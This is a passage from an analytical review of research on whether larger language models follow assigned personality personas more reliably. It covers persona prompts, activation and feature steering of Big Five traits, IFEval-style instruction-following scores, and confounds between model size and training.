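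The default mostly made characters more cautious. Only seven of the 240 continued stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but in all six models' continuations she neither accepts nor refuses before the story ends.

The gains probably understate the effect of personas. When the persona is removed for a single decision, the earlier scenes still show the character acting on it, and a model can continue that pattern without the description. The pooled results hint at this. Where the persona called for crossing a line, the "default" model did so 66 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent with the persona in place, and an assistant with no character to follow would be expected to do so much less often. Random variation has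 the opposite effect on the gains, since a model can choose differently on a second attempt even when its prompt is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also found little relation between how accurately characters described their traits in interviews and how much their personas changed their actions, with a rank correlation between −0.22 and 0.09 in every model. In one story, a character who placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for it. She then backed away from a forceful action that her persona called for, as the model also did without the persona.

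These correlations are weaker evidence of a gap between interview answers and behaviour than they appear. Average interview scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with behaviour. A persona can also only change an action if the model's default differs from what the character would do, so a mild character could get a perfect interview score and show no measured effect while behaving exactly as described. The villain who backed down is better evidence of a gap than the correlations are.

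*ANIMASK* doesn't compare model sizes, and its six models come from six developers, but its method would be useful for such a comparison. If larger models' default behaviour suits more characters, their adherence will rise with size even if personas affect them no more than they affect smaller models.

### Whether people are the right standard

The Milgram result counts as a failure only if an agreeable model should do what agreeable people did. The persona in that experiment drew on adjectives such as "kind", "moral" and "sympathetic", and an extremely kind and moral character would stop hurting the learner. The researchers noticed that agreeable teachers often apologised and showed remorse. In people, agreeableness also includes a wish to get along with whoever is in the room, in this case the experimenter, so the model and the human participants responded to different parts of the same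 trait.

On this view, GPT-4o showed a very large behavioural effect, with teachers withdrawing 28 levels earlier at one extreme than at the other, but it didn't show the association found in humans. Some of the directions predicted in *The Personality Illusion* are debatable in the same way. Han and colleagues expected self-regulation to go with more sycophancy, because flattering people well takes self-control, but one could equally expect a self-controlled person to resist pressure.

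The right standard depends on the use. Someone who uses models to predict how people will behave in an experiment needs them to reproduce the human association between trait and behaviour, and a model that reverses it will give wrong predictions however sensibly it reads the prompt. If the goal is a kind tutor, the model needs to act on what "kind" means. To judge whether larger models act more reliably on the traits in their prompts, the difference in behaviour between low-trait and high-trait prompts is the better measure, with human data as a check on whether the task is relevant to the trait.

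The irregular steps in the Ultimatum Game are a problem whichever direction matches human data. If a model accepts more offers at one level of agreeableness and fewer at the next, adjusting the level does not give fine control over its behaviour.

### Behaviour that training is meant to prevent

Developers train models not to be sycophantic, biased or harmful, so a model that ignores a persona in these tasks may be working as intended. An agreeable assistant that doesn't abandon a moral judgement just because a user disagrees is arguably better than one that does. Zakazov and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their Milgram experiment but discarded it because it kept apologising that it couldn't pretend. Scoring this as a failure to play a character measures the developer's policy.

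*ANIMASK* gives this objection some support. Characters did something weaker than their persona called for in only 3 per cent of decisions when it called for pressing a point, but in 20 per cent when it called for crossing a line. GPT-5.5 followed the persona in 64 per cent of the line-crossing decisions and the other models in 79 to 87 per cent, a difference that probably reflects training more than ability.

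But safety training can't be the whole explanation. The least agreeable teachers still carried on with the shocks, and low-agreeableness prompts still cut moral accuracy by 17 to 34 points in all five models that Fitz and colleagues tested. Safety training also doesn't explain why a persona for self-control had no detectable effect on the number of cards turned over, since caution in a card game is harmless. A fair test of model size would use traits and choices that developers have no reason to suppress, such as how an orderly character plans a trip, and would report refusals separately from other departures from the persona.

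### How far a few tasks can go

Most of these experiments use one or two tasks per trait, and even in people a broad trait predicts any single behaviour poorly. Adding tasks helps because the influences peculiar to each one average out. If a trait has a correlation of r with each of k tasks, and the tasks have an average correlation of s with one another, then:

correlation of the trait with the average of the tasks = r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × s)

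If each task correlates 0.2 with the trait (r) and 0.1 with each other task (s), the average of ten tasks correlates 0.46 with the trait. A model could therefore look incoherent in the card game but reasonably coherent over ten games of risk.

Averaging would not always remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues studied thousands of decisions and still found that personas changed fewer than one in five, and the openness result in the Ultimatum Game was opposite to the human trend in all seven models. But more tasks would make it easier to tell whether a difference like the one between Llama 3 8B and 70B reflects agreeableness in general or only how the two models react when a user says they are wrong.

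## Experiments that alter internal activations

Llama 3 70B changed its behaviour more than Llama 3 8B under the same persona prompts, but it may only have understood the prompts better. Researchers can get around this problem with steering, which induces the trait by changing the model's activations as it runs and leaves the prompt unchanged. If size still makes a difference under steering, prompt comprehension can't be the only reason. Comprehension still plays some part, because the model has to understand the task, and researchers usually locate the trait by having the model read examples of it.

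### Finding a trait and turning it up

The search starts from pairs of texts that differ in the trait and as little else as possible. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. In one pair, a boss needs a project by the end of the day, and the writer either organises the work to meet the deadline or puts it off. The researchers used 500 pairs per trait and recorded the model's activations for every text.

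The simplest way to use such recordings is to average them and subtract:

v = average activation for high-trait texts − average activation for low-trait texts

The result, v, is a direction from the low end of the trait to the high end. While the model works on a task, the researchers add it to the activations in one or more layers:

new activation = old activation + β × v ÷ length of v

The strength β sets how far the activations move. A negative β moves them towards the low end.

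Some researchers alter individual neurons instead. They look for neurons that are active much more often in high-trait texts than in low-trait ones, then strengthen those and suppress the neurons associated with the opposite end of the trait. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons, and each has its own direction, which researchers can add in the same way as v.

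A feature that responds to a trait may not help produce it. Zhang and colleagues found one that was active in 88 per cent of conscientious reactions and only 10 per cent of unconscientious ones. When they steered with it, the model said at every strength they tried that it would stay calm and focused. They therefore tested each candidate feature by steering with it and checking whether the answers changed in line with the trait. Psychologists checked 723 candidates and accepted only 138.

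### Qwen2.5 at five sizes

The broadest comparison of sizes comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They steered the neurons of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters towards the high and low ends of each Big Five trait, ten conditions in all. Each steered model answered the same benchmark questions as its unsteered version, at temperature zero. The effect of a condition is:

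effect = accuracy with steering − accuracy without steering

For each model size and benchmark, the researchers took the median of the ten effects, ignoring their signs. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a word limit, the effect stayed large at all five sizes. On two reasoning benchmarks, BBH (a mix of difficult tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics), the effect was largest at 7 billion parameters and fell sharply to little more than noise at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models develop ways of reasoning that personas disturb less.

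The rise up to 7 billion parameters may be weak evidence about personas. Without steering, the 0.5B model scored only 11.7 per cent on BBH, compared with 66.7 per cent for the 7B model, so the smallest model had very little accuracy to lose. The fall at 14 billion is more interesting, because that model scored 78.2 per cent without steering and had plenty of accuracy to lose.

The effects may also have little to do with the traits. The researchers ran the same ten conditions on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families, including Qwen2.5 7B. On average, every condition raised IFEval accuracy, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and lowered BBH accuracy, by as much as 39.5 points. Steering towards either agreeableness or disagreeableness therefore made the models better at following instructions. A trait's effect should depend on its direction, so most of this looks like a side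 effect of simply altering the neurons. The comparison of sizes ignores the sign of each change, so it can't separate this side effect from the effect of the trait.

Subtracting the low-trait score from the high-trait score removes whatever the two conditions share. The absolute difference averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion and 4 for neuroticism, but Chen and colleagues report it only for all models together. The direction of the difference matched research on people in 14 of 19 comparisons. For openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, they expected better scores at the high end based on that research, so a model would also match if low-trait steering simply damaged it more than high-trait steering did.

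Even a clean effect on accuracy would be indirect evidence about behaviour. Agreeableness doesn't imply any particular ability at mathematics, so a model could show the trait in conversation and still solve the same problems as before. The 14B model's steadier reasoning might be desirable, since someone who wants a warm tutor still wants the right answers.

It could also mean that the steering was weaker. Chen and colleagues don't report the steering strengths they used or check how strongly each size showed the induced traits. If the same setting moved the 14B model less, its reasoning would suffer less even if it were no more robust. The large effect on IFEval shows that steering still affected the 14B model, but not that it induced the traits equally well.

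### Matching the strength

The same steering strength can have very different effects in two models, because their activations can differ in length. Adding a vector of length 5 greatly changes an activation of length 10 but barely changes one of length 1,000. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that the best strengths were 3 to 9 for Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 for Qwen3 4B, and 1,000 to 1,800 for Gemma 3 4B, which is about the same size as Qwen3 4B.

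One way around this is to adjust the strength until two models show the trait equally well on one measure, then compare them on another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B come close to this comparison, although the study was not designed for it. They induced emotions such as joy and anger by prompting, by adding vectors to two middle layers, and by fine-tuning (further training on emotional text). A judge model named the emotion in the tested model's open-ended answers, and the tested model picked its own emotion from a list. The table shows how often the judge's label and the model's own choice matched the target emotion.

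| Method | Text, 8B | Text, 70B | Self-report, 8B | Self-report, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Added vector, strength 5 (8B) and 6 (70B) | 73% | 75% | 99% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,024 steps | 72% | 59% | 39% | 30% |

With the added vector, the two models wrote equally emotional text, but the 70B model rarely chose the matching emotion from the list. The usual worry about personas is the reverse, that a model's self-report changes but its behaviour doesn't. At a vector strength of 9, the 70B model chose the matching emotion 59 per cent of the time, but its coherence rating fell to 1.6 out of 5. When prompted instead, both models could copy the emotion from their input.

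Size may not be the cause of the difference between the two models. In the 8B model, steering changed the self-report only at layers 16 and 17, although steering at many other layers changed the text. The researchers searched the 70B model's 80 layers in blocks of eight before narrowing the range, so they may have missed the layers that most affect its self-report. The comparison also concerns emotions, which are passing states, and the study did not compare the two sizes on the Big Five personality traits.

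It does compare methods for the Big Five in the 8B model. For extraversion, fine-tuning strongly changed questionnaire answers but had less effect on what the model proposed to do in TRAIT's scenarios and on its writing style. Vectors applied to a narrow band of layers did as well as or better than the best prompt on both measures. The prompt with examples pushed nearly all the scenario answers to the same extreme rating. A questionnaire would therefore give a misleading ranking of the three methods. Across all five traits, prompting was still the most effective overall, though vectors allowed finer control over intensity.

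### A steadier Gemma, or a more stubborn one

*Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2B is a first-generation model and Gemma 2 9B is a second-generation one, so they differ in training as well as size.

The researchers steered the model with two sets of directions. For a person's background, such as being poor or having a strained family, they used sparse autoencoder features. For what they call pressures, such as assertiveness or gregariousness, they extracted directions by contrasting the model's activations under opposite prompts. They then measured how many points each TRAIT score changed.

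| Steering | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Background features | 0 to 52.5 points | 0 to 7.1 points |
| Pressure directions | 0.4 to 53.5 points | 0.1 to 27.7 points |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a larger model may express its personality more stably. Whether that counts as an advantage depends on what the steering was meant to do. A feature for poverty has no obvious connection with agreeableness, so a model whose agreeableness stays put is arguably behaving well. But steering towards gregariousness ought to raise extraversion, and there a small change would be a failure. The ranges mix intended changes with unintended ones. A more informative measure would be:

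selectivity = change in the targeted trait ÷ average change in the other traits

A reliable model would have a high selectivity, while a model that resisted all steering would have small changes everywhere.

The smaller model's large changes might also come from disrupted answers. Since random choices on TRAIT score about 50, steering that made the model answer at random would move a score near 0 or 100 by about 50 points. At a steering strength of 2,000, Gemma 2B responded to a question about offensive language by repeating "WOMAN". Yang and colleagues used a strength of 200 in the experiment, but the scores alone can't show whether that still disrupted some answers.

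The two models also did not receive equivalent steering. The researchers added the background features at a strength of 800 in layer 31 of the 9B model, and at a strength of 200 in layer 12 of the 2B model. They chose each strength by looking for the point where the model's preferences among answer options stabilised. Even so, the 9B model's answer to one question about offensive language changed from no at 400 to yes at 600 and 800, then back to no at 1,000. A comparison that uses one strength per model could therefore easily give a different result at other strengths.

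The researchers found the pressure directions by having the model read instructions beginning "Imagine you are a person who", and they acknowledge that this approach depends heavily on how well the model follows instructions. A small model may therefore yield a poorer direction. The wording of the achievement striving prompts is also a problem. Both describe someone who strives, one sacrificing relationships and the other keeping them in balance, so the resulting direction may have more to do with balance than with striving.

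### From a feature to social tasks

Zhang and colleagues checked directly for disrupted answers. They used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and chose one feature for each of five traits. Four of the features responded mainly to recognisable words and phrases, such as "gently" and "empathy" for agreeableness, and also to sentence boundaries. The conscientiousness feature was most active at full stops, perhaps because it reflects the meaning of the whole preceding sentence. All five features still distinguished high from low reactions after a language model had reworded the texts.

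The model then answered TRAIT's questions in its own words and picked an option. The researchers discarded incoherent or unusable answers and reported how many were left. The table gives the percentage of usable answers that chose a high-trait option, first with steering or prompting towards the low end of the trait and then towards the high end.

| Trait | Default | Single feature | Persona prompt | Difference vector |
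|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 63 to 78 | 61 to 76 | 42 to 81 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 83 to 90 | 82 to 86 | 76 to 72 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 40 to 66 | 21 to 57 | 14 to 30 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 10 to 44 | 13 to 22 | 13 to 93 |
| Openness | 52 | 52 to 54 | 40 to 62 | 35 to 61 |

The difference vector's strong result for neuroticism is less convincing than it looks, because only 14 per cent of the answers at the high end were usable. In one of the unusable answers, the model repeated that it felt stuck and didn't know what to do. With the single features, at least 94 per cent of answers were usable in every condition.

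The single features moved the scores by 17 points on average between the two ends, the same as the persona prompt. They did much better than the prompt on neuroticism and much worse on openness, where the score hardly moved. A model that resists a prompted trait may still show it under steering. For neuroticism, this suggests that the 8B model has relevant knowledge that the prompt doesn't fully bring out.

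Finally, the researchers used the same features while the model took SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities based on social scripts. Accuracy on responsibility management was 45 per cent with the conscientiousness feature set low, 57 by default and 62 with it set high. The extraversion feature raised expressive skill from 41 per cent at the low end to 52 at the high end, but lowered detail management from 57 to 41. Zhang and colleagues consider these gains and losses consistent with research on people.

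Some of the results fit less well. Steering towards extraversion also cut ethical competence from 63 to 36 per cent, which the researchers don't explain, and steering towards neuroticism improved the capacity for social warmth. The tests for some abilities also seem very short. Scores for artistic skill were 46, 62 and 77 per cent, which correspond to 6, 8 and 10 right answers out of 13. The researchers report no significance tests, and with so many abilities to choose from, some would probably match the human findings by chance.

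SocialEval also scores whether an answer is right, so it has the same weakness as the Qwen benchmarks. Lower accuracy on managing responsibilities may show that the model is acting carelessly, but general damage to the model would lower accuracy too. The conscientiousness feature is more convincing because it raised some scores above the default as well as lowering others. Lowering agreeableness cut the anger management score from 52 to 29 per cent, while raising it left the score at 52, probably because the model is already agreeable by default.

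## Instruction-following tests across model sizes

The usual explanation for any effect of size on induced traits is that a persona prompt is an instruction, and larger models follow instructions better. Steering can't test this explanation directly, because it induces a trait without telling the model to show it. If the explanation is right for prompted traits, instruction-following scores should rise with size over the same range as trait control and the behavioural effect. Among models of similar size, those that follow instructions better should also act more on their personas.

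### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, the most widely used test, has 541 prompts. Each combines an ordinary task with one to three constraints that a short program can check, such as leaving out commas, keeping to a word limit or ending with a given phrase. The prompts contain 834 constraints of 25 types. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, and the instruction-level score is the share of all constraints met. Each score has a strict version and a loose version, which ignores things like an introductory first line.

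The prompt-level score is lower because one failure spoils the whole prompt. About 56 per cent of the prompts have one constraint, 33 per cent have two and the rest have three. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability q, then:

prompt-level score = 0.564q + 0.331q² + 0.105q³

*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports an instruction-level score of 77.6 per cent for a Qwen2.5 7B model with some further training. The formula predicts a prompt-level score of 68.6 per cent, close to the actual 70.2. Some developers report other versions of the score. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), for example, gives the average of all four scores, so its figures aren't comparable with instruction-level or prompt-level scores.

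*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that high IFEval scores partly reflect training on its 25 constraint types. Some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80 per cent on IFEval. The researchers built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

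They also showed that training can improve instruction-following without any change in model size. Rewarding Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, whenever a program confirmed that its response met a constraint raised its scores from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench.

### How a trait differs from a constraint

A high IFEval score shows that a model can follow a rule such as "Use no commas", which makes clear what counts as failure. It doesn't show that the model can work out what a vague description requires. For example, "You are extremely disagreeable" doesn't specify how the model should show this, towards whom, or whether it still applies when the user needs help.

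A trait should also last for the whole conversation, whereas an IFEval constraint covers a single response. IFBench has a version with several turns, but the constraint comes in the last turn and applies only to a rewrite of the previous answer. FollowBench is closer to a persona test because it includes constraints on style and situation. As *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains, it uses a language model as the judge because no program can check such constraints.

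Training for checkable constraints can even reduce qualities that a program can't check. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to prioritize the rule. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from about 34 to 21. A model trained this way might likewise keep to a word limit at the expense of its persona.

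### Scores within one family

Chen and colleagues measured IFEval accuracy for five sizes of Qwen2.5 before steering the models. Qwen2.5's developer, Alibaba, reports its own strict prompt-level scores in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). For the next generation, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports independent scores, shown here for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

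| Size (Qwen2.5 / Qwen3) | Qwen2.5, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, developer | Qwen3, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B / 0.6B | 19.8% | 27.9% | not tested |
| 1.5B / 1.7B | 21.3% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| 3B / 4B | 37.5% | 58.2% | 73.0% |
| 7B / 8B | 44.6% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| 14B | 41.4% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| 32B | not tested | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| 72B | not tested | 84.1% | no such model |

The scoring rule can't explain why the first column is so much lower than the second. Chen and colleagues used the strict evaluator but don't state whether they counted prompts or instructions. The developer's version gives the lowest scores of the four, so any other would have raised their scores. A problem in their set-up seems more likely. A model can score badly if the prompt lacks the formatting used in its instruction tuning, or if a length limit cuts off its response before the required ending. The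 three models they tested from other families also scored low, between 34 and 48 per cent, so the problem probably isn't specific to Qwen. The further-trained Qwen2.5 7B's score of 70.2 per cent supports the developer's figure.

The drop in the first column between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models may also be noise. With 541 prompts, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p) ÷ 541), or about 2.1 points here. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 3.0 points, and the drop was 3.2 points. The developer's scores rise by almost 10 points between the same two sizes.

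In the developer's figures, each doubling of size adds about 11 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only about 4 between 7 and 72 billion. The independent Qwen3 scores barely rise after 4 billion. Alibaba's own Qwen3 scores, in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), also rise steeply and then level off. With reasoning switched on, they are 59.2 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 72.5 at 1.7 billion, 81.9 at 4 billion and 85.0 at 8 billion. The independent scores with reasoning are 11 to 14 points lower for the same models, so who runs the test can affect the score more than doubling the model's size.

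Training matters at least as much as size. In *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen1.5 scored 55.8 with 72 billion parameters and 57.5 with 110 billion. Qwen2, the next generation, scored 77.6 with 72 billion. Alibaba also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It scored 59.0, level with Qwen3 0.6B and 16 points below Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

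These scores rise over roughly the same range of model sizes as trait control. In the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest gain from a persona description came between 1 billion and 3 or 4 billion parameters, where IFEval scores also rise quickly. But many abilities improve over this range. Chen and colleagues' unsteered Qwen2.5 models scored 14, 38, 66, 82 and 90 per cent on school mathematics as size increased, and skill at arithmetic is not a plausible cause of agreeableness. The overlap is therefore weak support for the explanation.

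Better instruction-following explains the results less well for larger models. In Alibaba's instruction-following tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.0 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.6. In the slightly older Llama 3 pair, agreeableness prompts changed sycophancy more than twice as much in the 70B model as in the 8B one. The two scales aren't comparable, but it would be surprising if such a modest improvement in following constraints explained such a large difference in sycophancy.

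### Experts, names and favourite colours

A model that follows instructions well should adapt to a persona when it matters for the task and otherwise ignore it. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, in subjects from law to algebra. The models tested were three sizes each of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 72 billion).

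Some personas were experts. The researchers wrote one for each task, such as "an expert in biology", and had Gemma 2 27B write others for each question at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. Other personas had a level of education, from none to graduate school, or expertise in an unrelated field. The irrelevant personas had only one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. The study defines three measures:

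expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert persona − accuracy with no persona

robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant persona − accuracy with no persona)

fidelity = Kendall's τ between the expected order of the personas and the order of their accuracy

Expert personas left accuracy unchanged or improved it in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant personas did more damage than one would expect, with drops of almost 30 points in the worst cases. Names or colours had a significant, usually harmful effect in 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was among the most affected.

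Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because robustness is measured by the worst result from several personas. If names made no difference and each comparison used the usual 5 per cent threshold without correction, at least one of twelve independent comparisons would look significantly harmful about 26 per cent of the time. For six colours, the figure would be 14 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because the comparisons share a baseline and so aren't independent. But a regression over all the tasks found that irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average, so the effect isn't only due to chance.

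To estimate the effect of size, the researchers fitted this regression to each measure:

measure = a + b × size category + an adjustment for each combination of family and task

The four size categories were 2 to 3 billion parameters, 7 to 9 billion, 27 billion, and 70 to 72 billion. Larger size significantly increased both the advantage from experts written for each question and fidelity to how closely the expertise matched the task. It had no significant effect on robustness, the advantage from hand-written experts, or fidelity to education or specialisation. The 27-billion category contains only a Gemma model, and treating the categories as equal steps is a simplification.

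Larger models adapted better to personas that suited the question, but they didn't reliably get better at ignoring a persona's favourite colour. This doesn't contradict the instruction-following explanation, since nobody had told them to ignore it. The researchers then tested three revised prompts. The first said that attributes that don't contribute to the task should not influence the answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined the two.

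These prompts hurt performance in smaller models but made Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B more robust, and both kept the advantage from expert personas. This is better support for the explanation, because the benefit of an explicit instruction about personas depended on model size. But the evidence comes from only two large models, and even in those the added instructions didn't consistently improve fidelity.

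### A persona and a word limit in the same prompt

If following a persona and following constraints use some of the same instruction-following ability, that ability should help a model do both at once. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, using requests from real conversations in which a user had given the model a role. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one included a phrase such as "as a data scientist". Both versions had the same one to three IFEval-style constraints, which the official IFEval program checked.

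The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy with and without the role. The last column gives the largest Qwen3.5 model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how well the response reflected the role's perspective and experience. Three people who checked a sample agreed closely with these ratings.

| Model | Constraints met, no persona | Constraints met, persona | Persona rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | 71.4 |
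| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 80.3% | 53.2% | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (17B active) | 84.5% | 55.6% | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | 46.7 |

Every model met the constraints less often with a persona, by 17 to 30 points. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss grew with size, from 24.5 points in the smallest model to 28.9 in the largest. The largest model's lead over the smallest therefore shrank from 7.6 points without a persona to 3.2 with one. A data scientist persona doesn't require breaking a word limit, so a model that was better at following all its instructions would lose less. However, the largest model also started with higher accuracy than the smallest, and models of every size lost about a third of their accuracy.

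The largest Qwen3.5 model also had the highest persona rating, though it rated its own responses. Larger models may stay in character more closely and follow the constraints less as a result. Consistent with this, accuracy fell most for constraints on the body of the response, such as required keywords and length, and less for constraints on the parts around it, such as titles. Responses in character were longer, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

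The personas did increase expert content in most models. The Qwen3.5 models gained 18 to 20 points on this measure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. However, these personas were professional roles. A role like "cardiologist" encourages the model to elaborate, and a prompt to be quiet or orderly might interfere much less with following constraints.

### Whether personas help or harm instruction-following

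Chen and colleagues found the opposite for steering, which raised average IFEval accuracy when models were steered toward either end of every trait. Their four models averaged only 41.6 per cent without steering and still less than 57 per cent with it, well below what models of this size usually score. Steering may have made up for a fault in the set-up, for instance by changing the form of the responses.

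Prompting a model could also have different effects from steering it by changing its activations. The role phrase adds text that may make the constraints harder to follow, whereas steering adds no text. Running the paired requests with steering instead of the role phrase would show whether this difference matters.

The evidence that persona prompts harm strict instruction-following is stronger, because all eight models lost accuracy and a program scored the responses. It also fits the finding that answers to general instructions improved as personas faded over a hundred rounds of dialogue. *Principled Personas* doesn't contradict it, because that study scored whether answers were right and added no constraints on length or wording. Still, a loss of a quarter of all prompts from a few added words is very large, and it would be good for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

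### Overriding a default

A persona often calls for something that the model wouldn't do by default. IFEval barely tests this, because models are rarely trained to resist instructions like avoiding commas. Older work suggests that size can help. Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models examples whose labels contradicted what the models had learned in training, and found that larger models were more likely to follow the examples. But labeling text in a short classification task is very different from playing a character, and the examples show the model exactly what to do.

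One task in *Principled Personas* also uses prompts that contradict the model's prior knowledge. The task's creators replaced the correct person's name in a passage with another, and the model has to answer from the altered passage. Expert personas helped or did no harm in all nine models. This shows that a suitable role needn't make it harder for a model to override its prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that larger models do this better.

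The education personas come closer to an unwelcome trait, because a model playing an uneducated person has to give worse answers than it could. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's level of education in 51 to 88 per cent of tasks. The smaller versions and all the Qwen models showed no significant relation between accuracy and education level in most tasks.

Qwen2.5 72B scores 84.1 per cent on IFEval, slightly more than Llama 3.1 70B (83.6) and clearly more than Gemma 2 27B (77.1), yet it followed the education personas less. Instruction-following ability does not explain this well. Something in Qwen's training may make it keep giving correct answers despite the persona. Whatever the cause, two models with nearly the same size and IFEval score can differ a lot in how far they act on a persona.

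### What a direct test would need

None of these studies correlates instruction-following scores with trait control or the behavioural effect across models, so the explanation has not been tested directly. The results of Ji and colleagues allow a rough calculation for text. Across their eight models, the rank correlation between constraints met without a persona and the persona rating is about 0.37, too weak to tell from chance with so few models. The correlation is low mostly because Llama 3.3 70B came second on constraints but had by far the lowest persona rating. Without that model it would be about 0.85, but there is no good reason to leave it out, and four of the other seven models belong to one family.

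Even a strong correlation wouldn't settle the matter, because instruction-following and persona effects could both rise with size for separate reasons. The explanation makes a more specific prediction, that size should add little once instruction-following is held constant. The partial correlation measures this:

r(size, behaviour, given IF) = (r_SB − r_SI × r_BI) ÷ √((1 − r_SI²) × (1 − r_BI²))

Here S is the logarithm of the parameter count, B the behavioural effect and I the instruction-following score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that size correlates at 0.8 with instruction-following and 0.6 with behaviour. If instruction-following correlates at 0.75 with behaviour, the partial correlation between size and behaviour is zero, and instruction-following explains the whole size effect. If it correlates at only 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.38, and instruction-following leaves much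 of the effect unexplained. Noise in the instruction-following score would also leave some partial correlation, so a value above zero wouldn't by itself show that instruction-following fails to explain the whole effect.

A cleaner experiment would use a single model. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score 9.8 points higher on IFEval, which matches the difference Alibaba reports between Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. Giving the model the same low-trait and high-trait prompts before and after such training would show whether better constraint-following changes how far it acts on a trait. If the prompts shifted its choices no more than before, IFEval would be measuring the wrong ability. Larger models might still be better at working out what a vague instruction implies. That ability is also hard to separate from understanding the trait, as Gemma 3 1B's failure on even a simple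 instruction showed.

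## Comparisons that separate size from training

Testing one model before and after extra training shows the effect of that training, since the model's size stays fixed. Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in size but share their training. Developers rarely release such models, so most comparisons of small and large models also compare different training regimes.

### What changes along with size

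Models from different families differ in data, instruction tuning, architecture and release date, and any of these can outweigh size. In *OLMES* (2024), a standard for scoring models on general benchmarks, the larger models in each release scored higher, so Llama 2 13B beat Llama 2 7B. But Llama 3 8B also beat Llama 2 13B, and comparing only those two would suggest that smaller models are better.

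Models that share a family name can differ in training as well as size. The four Llama models that Han and colleagues tested come from four different releases, Llama 3.2 (3B), 3 (8B), 3.3 (70B) and 3.1 (405B). The larger Qwen models that Kovač and colleagues studied had been trained on more data than the smaller ones. Some developers also make small models by training them on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A distilled model may reproduce some of the larger model's behavior, which would make the effect of size look smaller than it is. It can also perform worse than an ordinary model of its size, as DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B did on IFEval.

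Differences in training can hide an effect of size as well as create one. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters and found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of them. The effect was strongest in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and was not significant in the smallest (Qwen3 0.6B) or the largest (GPT-OSS 20B). The paper reports no clear relationship with size. But those two models also differ in developer, data and tuning. The effect could grow with size within every model family and still show no trend across all 13 models.

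### Eighteen models on one line

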